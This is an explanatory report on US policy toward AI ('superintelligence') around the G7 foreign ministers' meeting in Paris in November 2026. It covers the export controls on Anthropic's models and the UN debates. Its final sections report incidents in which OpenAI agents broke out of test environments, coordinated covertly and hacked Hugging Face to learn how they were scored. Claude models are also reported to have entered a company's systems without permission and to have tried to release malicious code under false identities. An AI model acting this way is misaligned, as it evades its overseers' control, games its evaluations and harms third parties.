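# Marco Rubio's innovation-first position on superintelligence at the G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris, November 2026

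## The Paris meeting and the two meanings of "superintelligence"

The foreign ministers of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of large industrial democracies, met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, wrote on arrival that the ministers would work towards real accountability at the United Nations and promote an innovation-first approach to "superintelligence". The White House uses that word for artificial intelligence (AI), according to the Spanish news agency EFE's report *Rubio espera un G7 centrado rendición de cuentas en la ONU* (2026).

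France, the host, had put AI on the agenda as a matter of international security. In this framing, AI is primarily a source of risks to states and the public, such as cyberattacks, misuse or loss of control, and governments should manage those risks together. Rubio's innovation-first position was instead that governments should above all speed the development and spread of AI, and that international rules mainly get in the way.

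Rubio's counterparts were Johann Wadephul of Germany, Ed Miliband of Britain, Anita Anand of Canada, Jean-Noël Barrot of France, Antonio Tajani of Italy and Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan, according to AFP's *Les ministres du G7 réunis en France sur fond de tensions* (2026). The European Union's High Representative for foreign policy also took part. They met at the French Foreign Ministry on the Quai d'Orsay. Paris seems to have been chosen late. On 4 November, the local journalist Margot Geay (2026), in *Pourquoi Marseille accueille le G7 des ministres des Affaires étrangères en novembre ?*, still gave the venue as the Palais du Pharo in Marseille.

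### The G7 and its texts

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group grew out of a 1975 economic summit and has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The leaders hold a summit once a year (in 2026, at Évian-les-Bains in June), and ministers for particular fields meet before and after it to prepare its decisions or carry them out.

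G7 ministers work partly on instructions from their leaders. In a text on critical minerals that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the leaders told the relevant ministers to set a target before the end of the year for reducing dependence on single suppliers. In Paris, the foreign ministers reviewed the air-defence equipment that the G7 had pledged to Ukraine at Évian, according to their *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office put online.

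Foreign ministers can take a common line on a war, coordinate sanctions and set up joint projects. Their work against drug smuggling is a fair example of how much they can do. In March 2026 they created a task force to build a network of ports against maritime trafficking, according to a French press release in the archive of the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. Reuters' *France launches G7+ ports alliance to target global narcotics routes* (2026) reports that France launched the network on 9 November, linking major ports, customs services and international organisations. The participants can share intelligence and compare methods, but the G7 gives them no new legal powers.

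The same limit applies to AI. A foreign minister cannot oblige a company to test a model or report an accident, which is a matter for legislatures and regulators at home, and the G7 cannot write rules for countries outside it. The ministers in Paris could, however, settle how their governments would speak and act on AI abroad, including at the United Nations. The G7's digital ministers, who deal with the technology more directly, had met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

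Members take turns at the presidency, each for a calendar year. Canada held it in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. The presiding government chooses the venue, proposes the agenda, invites guests and drafts common texts first, which gives it considerable influence over what the others spend their time on. Canada invited Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa and Ukraine to the foreign ministers' meeting at Niagara in November 2025 to discuss maritime security, critical minerals, economic resilience and energy, according to commonspace.eu's *G7 foreign ministers issue wide ranging statement after their meeting in Canada*. A year later France left out India, Mexico and South Africa, brought in Egypt and scheduled a meeting on AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay*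 (2026), a communiqué on the ministers' first formal meeting in March, describes the aim of the French presidency as making the G7 a space for dialogue and consultation among the major economies.

However, a presidency cannot consent on behalf of the other members, and only some G7 texts need their consent. A joint declaration requires the agreement of all the G7 foreign ministers and the EU's High Representative, so any one government can block a sentence it dislikes. The declaration commits their governments politically but has no legal force, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment and some loss of trust. The presiding country issues a chair's statement on its own authority and does not need every member's agreement.

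The wording of a G7 text usually shows whether all the members agreed to it or one country issued it alone. After the March meeting, the G7 Foreign Ministers (2026) issued a statement on Iran that opens with "We" and lists all seven countries and the High Representative. In its press release on the same meeting, the French presidency referred to its colleagues as "the partners" and announced a regional conference that France would organise. The leaders' declarations at Évian are also agreed texts. The G7 members adopted them unanimously, according to Focus 2030, an organisation that follows development policy.

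A sentence in a joint declaration is better evidence of the American position than one in a chair's statement, because Rubio had to agree to it. The chair's statement on AI security from the digital ministers' meeting in October doesn't show how much of it Washington accepted. Agreed wording still needs careful reading, because negotiators often reach unanimity by making a sentence vaguer. If a joint text omits a point, one government may have objected or nobody may have raised it.

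In Paris, the ministers agreed on a joint declaration, which the FCDO published on 11 November. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press had reported on the first morning, in *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies* (2026), that French officials had signalled in advance there would be no joint communiqué. The declaration includes a warning about the use of AI for cyberattacks and crime, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

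### The agenda in Paris

AI was a small part of a crowded programme, and nobody ranked it above Ukraine or the Middle East. Lee named it among the main topics, alongside the war in Ukraine, the conflict with Iran and energy, but the French Foreign Ministry planned only one meeting on it. *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, a briefing the German Federal Foreign Office published on the opening day, put Ukraine at the top of the agenda, while French diplomats expected the Middle East to be the central subject, as it had been in March.

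The meeting came at an awkward time for the Europeans because American mediators were about to bring Russian and Ukrainian officials together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and the European ministers wanted a say in any settlement that would affect their security. The Ukrainian foreign minister came to Paris for part of the talks.

The energy question was largely about Iran. In the spring the United States had begun strikes on Iran with Israel's support and without its allies' approval. The offensive led to the blocking of the Strait of Hormuz, through which a large share of the world's oil passes, and energy prices rose sharply. AFP described the United States as isolated within the G7 ever since. France was also trying to assemble, within weeks, a replacement for the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, whose mandate was due to expire on 31 December.

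The list also included Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Venezuela, Cuba, Haiti, the Indo-Pacific and port security, according to Free Press Journal's *'Global Security Demands Decisive Action'* (2026), an Indian news report that drew on the French presidency's programme. France invited Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine to parts of the talks. The German Federal Foreign Office also listed the South Korean foreign minister and the director of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, among the guests. German diplomats expected a discussion of AI's effects on peace and security, which is close to how France had framed the subject.

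Rubio's public remarks before the meeting followed much the same order of priorities. Speaking to reporters in Florida on 8 November, he dealt with Iran, Ukraine and the International Criminal Court, and in a post on departure he called on allies to carry more of the burden in world crises. He posted about "superintelligence" and the United Nations only after he landed. In that post he set out what Washington wanted from the meeting, but it is a poor guide to how the ministers divided their two days.

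The allies also had reason to wonder how long any American position would last. Trump's Republican Party had lost control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and the Democrats were to take over in January. Paris was Rubio's first trip abroad since the elections. There was little sign that the result would change Trump's strategy, according to Associated Press' *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* (2026), and the president had just made Stephen Miller, a hard-liner, chief of staff. Rubio told reporters that the allies understood American politics and had experienced divided government themselves. Their doubts had begun before the election, with Washington's conduct over Ukraine, NATO and the International Criminal Court. Just over a week before the Paris meeting, a meeting of G20 foreign ministers that Rubio hosted in Atlanta had ended with little consensus.

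### Frontier AI and "superintelligence"

Much of the diplomacy on AI in 2026 concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysis, whereas a narrow system might only read X-rays or set prices. The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so a model stops counting as frontier AI when stronger ones overtake it. Only a few companies build such models. The heads of three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were due to join the leaders' discussions at Évian, according to Associated Press' *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI and US dominance* (2026).

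The term also appears in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of countries and companies signed on 9 November. Its signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". The Paris Call is not a G7 text, but it could be confused with one because the date and city coincide and because the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs released it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

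"Superintelligence" is harder to interpret because the word now has two meanings that differ enormously in scope. In the technical sense, it is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and people who study the risks of advanced AI generally still use it this way. A program that surpasses humans only at chess or at proving theorems does not meet this definition.

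Since September 2026, when President Trump renamed the technology, American officials have used "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind, including customer-service chatbots and systems for sorting medical scans. Quotation marks indicate that usage here. News agencies explained the word differently. The Spanish agency EFE treated it as simply the White House's term for AI. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported in *Рубио рассказал, что планируется обсудить на встрече глав МИД стран G7* (2026) that Trump had proposed it for a new stage in the development of AI technology, which suggests something narrower and more advanced. EFE's explanation fits the official usage better.

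Rubio's message, condensed, is that the United States wants innovation to come first in superintelligence. Official usage supports reading "superintelligence" here as "artificial intelligence", which makes the message a familiar kind of industrial policy, in which governments help companies develop and sell AI and regulate sparingly. In the technical sense, "superintelligence" refers to machines that outdo people at almost everything. On that reading, Washington wants to hurry towards such machines and asked its allies in Paris to put speed ahead of caution in building them. That would be a startling proposal from a foreign minister, since the fear that humans could lose control of such machines is among the main reasons people give for international rules on AI.

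Despite the substitution, Rubio may still have had a view on superintelligence in the technical sense. A label for all AI also covers any future system that far surpasses humans, so an innovation-first approach to "superintelligence" would, taken literally, apply to that system too. But his use of the word alone does not show that he had such a system in mind. The renaming has also left American officials without a short, separate term for this hypothetical system, so a minister who wanted to ask Rubio about it in Paris would have had to describe it.

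Rubio's phrase and the language of the Paris Call also differed in scope. A policy on "superintelligence" in the American sense applies to every business that makes or uses AI, while a policy on frontier models applies primarily to the few companies that build them. A government could consistently want light regulation for AI in general and outside testing for the strongest models.

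## February 2025 to August 2026: how the US innovation-first position formed

President Trump's administration had put innovation ahead of regulation since its first weeks in office. Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and then told agencies to roll back policies that hindered American AI innovation, according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*. Over the following year, his officials made the same case to other governments in Paris, at the United Nations and in New Delhi. But by the summer of 2026, the administration was also holding back the release of some of the strongest American models.

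### Statements from Paris to New Delhi

Vice President JD Vance presented the position abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) interpreted the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described it as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. According to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary, Vance conceded that safety concerns would not all disappear.

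The United States then did not sign the summit's joint statement, in which more than 60 countries pledged, among other things, to make AI more accessible (Associated Press, 2025). The statement set out shared aims and would not have legally bound the United States.

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation. Under this approach, companies may build and release products without first asking a government for permission. Sixteen months later, the US government demanded that an AI company get such permission.

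In July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's international chapter argued that the United States had to do more than promote AI at home and should drive the adoption of American systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. The aim was to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. The chapter's headings include exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

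The plan left room for cooperation among like-minded countries. It objected that too many international efforts had favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The title of Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) sums up one British objection to the alliance the US was offering. Premier Li Qiang presented China's own plan in Shanghai the same month, on 26 July. It dealt mainly with international governance, standards and norms, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. Global AI governance was now also a Chinese foreign-policy goal, which probably made it less appealing in Washington.

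Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the UN Security Council in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports his statement that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international organisations to place AI under "centralized control and global governance". He argued in part that the dangers did not justify such rules. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he called existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation". Other governments had repeatedly told the UN that they were worried about this risk.

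The next day the General Assembly opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where member states could give their views. UN Secretary-General António Guterres hoped it would help align national rules. The dialogue gave nobody control over AI, so Kratsios seems to have been objecting to where such talks might lead. Axios (2025) pointed out that the US position might leave the country outside any global agreement on how to deal with a disaster caused by AI. The US government told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". It argued that AI would reduce unintended harm in conflict and strengthen confidence in arms control agreements.

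In February 2026, Kratsios (2026) put the rejection more broadly in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also gave fuller reasons, many aimed at developing countries. He said AI governance had to be local because it had to serve the needs of particular people. He argued that a focus on speculative risks would give bureaucracies an excuse to centralise power, protect established companies and isolate poorer countries from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believed had gone unused for decades because of fear.

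Kratsios urged the other governments to stay out of international efforts that were purely symbolic or that took away their national self-determination. He recommended what he called real AI sovereignty, in which a country buys the best available technology, keeps its data at home and builds up its own companies. The United States would help with finance, a scheme to include foreign firms in American export packages, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

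Despite this speech, the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with the rest of the G7, China and the EU. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found this noteworthy because the Americans had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The administration was evidently willing to accept some joint statements on AI, so its agreement to a G7 declaration in November was not a reversal.

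In early June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was highly sceptical of "supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov reported that he still saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how far to cooperate. France's later agenda for the G7 ministers included some of the same topics.

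### The argument and the objections to it

The combined argument in these speeches and documents is that rules slow the development of AI, and that if American development slows, China takes the lead. On this view, international bodies are a bad place to write rules in any case, because rival states or established companies can bend them to their own interests. The United States should therefore build quickly, sell widely and leave rule-making to national governments.

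Much of the evidence that rules slow development comes from Europe. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, attributes delayed product launches and lost investment to the EU's approach to technology. The best objection is in Kratsios's own speech. He called adoption the "critical bottleneck" for AI and said that public distrust of the technology and companies' uncertainty about future rules limited it in the United States. Well-made rules can help with both. Kratsios said the right rules were updates to existing frameworks, written for particular uses and sectors. That is reasonable, but it implies that some rules speed AI up. So whether an international agreement on, say, testing the strongest models would slow development depends on its terms.

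The claim about China assumes that the country with the fastest laboratories also wins the world's customers. Chatham House argues that governments worried about depending on a foreign supplier may instead prefer capable Chinese open models, which they can download and run themselves, to a contract with an American firm. The White House responded by calling for leading American open models, and Kratsios promised buyers of American infrastructure that it would be theirs. That promise became harder to believe in June 2026, when an order from Washington cut off customers everywhere.

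A second difficulty is that a rule binding both countries might not change who is ahead. China says it wants global governance, and if the United States refuses, it won't find out whether China means it. CSIS is sceptical, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence. A shared limit would also do little unless each country could check that the other was complying. The fear of losing to China is therefore a stronger argument against rules that the United States adopts alone than against rules that China verifiably shares.

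The White House had some basis for fearing that rivals would capture international bodies, since it could point to Chinese companies' work on surveillance standards. But a government that stays away from a standards body makes it easier for rivals to capture. CSIS noted that the Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, whereas Kratsios at the UN seemed determined to shrink those bodies' role. His approach makes sense if a body without authority is not worth capturing and if American exports can spread American standards anyway. It works less well at the UN, where other members can carry on without Washington, as they did with the Global Dialogue. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects more fundamentally that global AI governance can hardly happen while one of the two AI superpowers rejects the idea.

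Another worry is that a licensing system may keep out smaller competitors, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. AEI's commentary warns that such a system would become a "competitive moat" around existing firms, and favours industry standards that practitioners revise as they learn. One answer is to write rules that apply only to frontier models, which few small companies can build anyway. Defenders of the American position can reply that thresholds tend to fall over time and that a small company may later want to build a frontier model. Even so, the objection doesn't justify preferring national rules to international ones, because incumbents can also capture a regulator in Washington, and informal arrangements suit companies with good access to officials.

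### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The administration's practice changed after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order to give the government access to such models before release. Trump pulled an early version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

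The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following procedure:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
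- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. (The G7 leaders took up a "trusted partners" scheme of their own at Évian later that month.) The order calls the framework voluntary, and a separate clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system this way, because the order invoked no statute that would allow one.

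The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found that some of the tasks resembled those in the Biden order that Trump had repealed. But Biden's order had dealt with AI safety, including whether models act in line with human values, while Trump's dealt mainly with cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. The briefing also identified a weakness in any voluntary scheme: a major developer could decline to take part.

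### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for the general public. The letter directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

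*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. American export rules let the Commerce Department use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under the rules on "deemed exports", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country.

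Lawyers disagreed about whether the rules extend that far. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible, partly because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. A user receives Fable's answers but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the model to that user. Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories copy models by training on huge numbers of the models' answers. But the rules exempt compiled software from deemed-export control even though skilled people can reverse-engineer it, and copying a model through its answers looks similar. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted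 foreigners of every nationality.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that users could jailbreak Fable, or get past its safeguards. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic answered that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also used the innovation-first argument against the administration, saying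 that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The security concern may still have been real, but a rule for one company is weak evidence of a general policy.

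In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The administration had earlier warned against rules that favour incumbents, but the dispute ended with some of the largest incumbents drafting a standard.

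### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, an authority sets a standard, examines a product and keeps it off the market until approving it. Conner (2026) called the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system for AI models in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argued that the measures together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The order created a government test and a period of early access. The export controls then showed companies what could happen if they refused a request.

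OpenAI's conduct two weeks later supports this reading. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The firm thought the new restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No published rule had required OpenAI to wait, but when it agreed to, it had just seen the government cut off all customers' access to a competitor's main product within hours.

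People who usually favour light regulation reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as effectively preapproval, and Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules a "shadow AI policy". "Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI and Anthropic faced that summer, but not the treatment of AI in general, which the administration still wanted to regulate lightly. The arrangement also lacked safeguards that a licensing statute could provide, such as published criteria and a way to challenge decisions in court. Conner wanted Congress to add them, and Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process.

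The administration could defend all this as consistent with what it had told other governments. Vance and Kratsios had objected to excessive regulation and to control by international bodies, but neither had denied that the United States might protect its own security. The June measures did, however, contradict the idea of innovation without permission. They also put foreign governments in an awkward position, because Washington would not discuss common controls on AI at the UN, yet had shown that it could shut off an American model in every country at once. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a British analysis from RUSI, describes the order and the letter as moving the question of who may use frontier AI out of open politics and into national security.

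The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or, as Conner noted, whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain had a direct interest in whether sharing was allowed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

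## September to early November 2026: Trump renames AI and rejects UN oversight

Despite the summer's restrictions on individual American models, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI. Kratsios repeated this in the Security Council the next day. Over the same two days, the UN Secretary-General, several European governments and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more international coordination. Trump also gave AI the new name that Rubio would use in Paris.

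### The General Assembly speech of 22 September

AI was one of nine subjects that the Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists from Trump's 37-minute speech, along with Iran, Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and UN reform. Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports his announcement that US government documents "and hopefully the world's" would from now on refer to AI as "super intelligence". Stan could not find an official White House transcript that day, and news organisations' versions of the speech differ in places, including on whether the new name is one word or two.

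Trump objected to the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake". He said the technology was amazing, not fake, "but we have to be careful". He also thought the new name sounded better and was more accurate, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026), a report from AFP. The claim to accuracy is hard to defend for AI as a whole, since many AI systems do one narrow job. Trump had been looking for a replacement for some days. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme intelligence". He used none of the three.

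The policy Trump set out in the speech predated the new name. He said the United States totally rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which is close to what Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier. He described AI as a race in which "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and claimed a large lead over China. He also said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

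He then compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, arguing that the people who had once said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone and that robots would attack. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) explained that Trump was referring to a 2018 UN report. The report estimated that the world was 12 years from long-term warming of more than 1.5 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels. It did not predict that everyone would die, and more recent studies put that threshold only a few years away.

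Trump's comparison with climate warnings fails even if one accepts his view of climate science, because many of the people warning about AI are not climate campaigners. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who build the technology and would earn more from it if nobody worried. Less than a week before the speech, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had told senators that Congress had about a year to act. People who forecast disasters sometimes exaggerate, but whether these people are right depends on evidence about AI systems, which Trump did not discuss.

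### How the new name spread

Trump made the change by announcing it from the podium. AFP placed it in a series of renamings that included the Gulf of Mexico, which he renamed the "Gulf of America" by executive order in 2025, and Lake Ontario, which he renamed "Lake America" in August during a trade dispute with Canada. Kratsios used the new term in the Security Council the next day, Trump put it in the name of a task force in October, and Rubio used it in November.

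Other governments showed little sign of adopting Trump's new term. According to Borenstein, the leaders who spoke after him on 22 September kept saying "artificial intelligence", including President Alexander Stubb of Finland, who called it the most consequential technology in human history. Kratsios was one of the few speakers to use the new word in the Security Council (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Anyone else who said "superintelligence" there may have meant it in the technical sense, since the meeting's subjects included loss of control over very capable systems.

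Speakers brought up AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that session's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University. Most of the world's governments were already discussing the subject under the older term, so replacing it would have taken much more than an announcement.

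### Guterres's speech

António Guterres had opened the debate less than an hour before Trump spoke. It was his farewell address to the assembled leaders as Secretary-General, and he had warned about AI in his first, a decade earlier. A few days before, he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In his most quoted lines, he said that life-and-death decisions "must never be surrendered to machines" and that killer robots had no place in the future.

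Guterres's proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted governments to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI and to add safeguards where the risks required them. He asked the United States and China to start a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow at the height of the Cold War, when the rivals recognised that they shared existential risks. He said the governments with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility to set up channels for dialogue, transparency and trust.

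Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" describes that request poorly, because a channel between two governments gives the UN no authority over either. Washington was already discussing such a channel. Before Xi Jinping's state visit that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries had talked about a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was writing of a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. The administration evidently objected to a global body but was open to some arrangements with foreign powers, even its main rival.

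Some of the other appeals that week were closer to what Trump was attacking. The leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards".

Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that neither Trump nor Guterres had been useful. He complained that Trump had made AI a non-issue and Guterres had made it a science-fiction film, when the interesting debate was over which mechanisms actually keep powerful autonomous systems under control. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Guterres, who did propose a mechanism, though not a technical one.

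### The scientific panel and its brief

Guterres could also draw on a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued on 21 September, the day before the speeches. It covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, and the risk of losing control of them. The General Assembly had created the panel in 2025 to give governments a common assessment of AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and cannot make rules. One of its two co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible.

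The brief's main evidence was an incident in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke out of the company's test environments. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, had already examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the company was scoring the test.

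Borenstein summarised the panel as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The July incident supports that cautious judgement, but not a much stronger one. It is good evidence that agents can escape isolation and cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, but weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and the intrusion lasted only days. Still, a slight chance of permanent harm can justify expensive precautions. Trump answered that the same people had been wrong about the climate, which did not address the panel's evidence.

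Two days later, Bengio used stronger language, telling the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent," according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A danger can be imminent and still unlikely to end in catastrophe, but a listener would hardly have guessed from that sentence that the panel had used the word "slight." A government that distrusted the UN could cite the difference to argue that the panel's co-chair was campaigning as well as assessing the risks.

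### Why France took AI to the Security Council

France held the Council's presidency in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting.

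The Security Council is responsible for international peace and security, so France had to show that AI belonged there and not only with economic or scientific bodies. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

Barrot gave a more concrete reason in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay published in the journal Le Grand Continent ten days before the Paris meeting. He wrote that he had convened the Council because of serious accidents that summer involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models had bypassed protections meant to keep them off the internet and had entered Hugging Face, by his account to steal the answers to their exercise. Barrot described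 the platform as Franco-American, which gave France a direct interest. METR gave a more complex account of the motive, in which the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring.

In the other accidents, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. Again, the models should have had no internet access. Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they are a very real threat when they do. He added that France knew only of the incidents reported to it, and that it would be naive to think there were no others.

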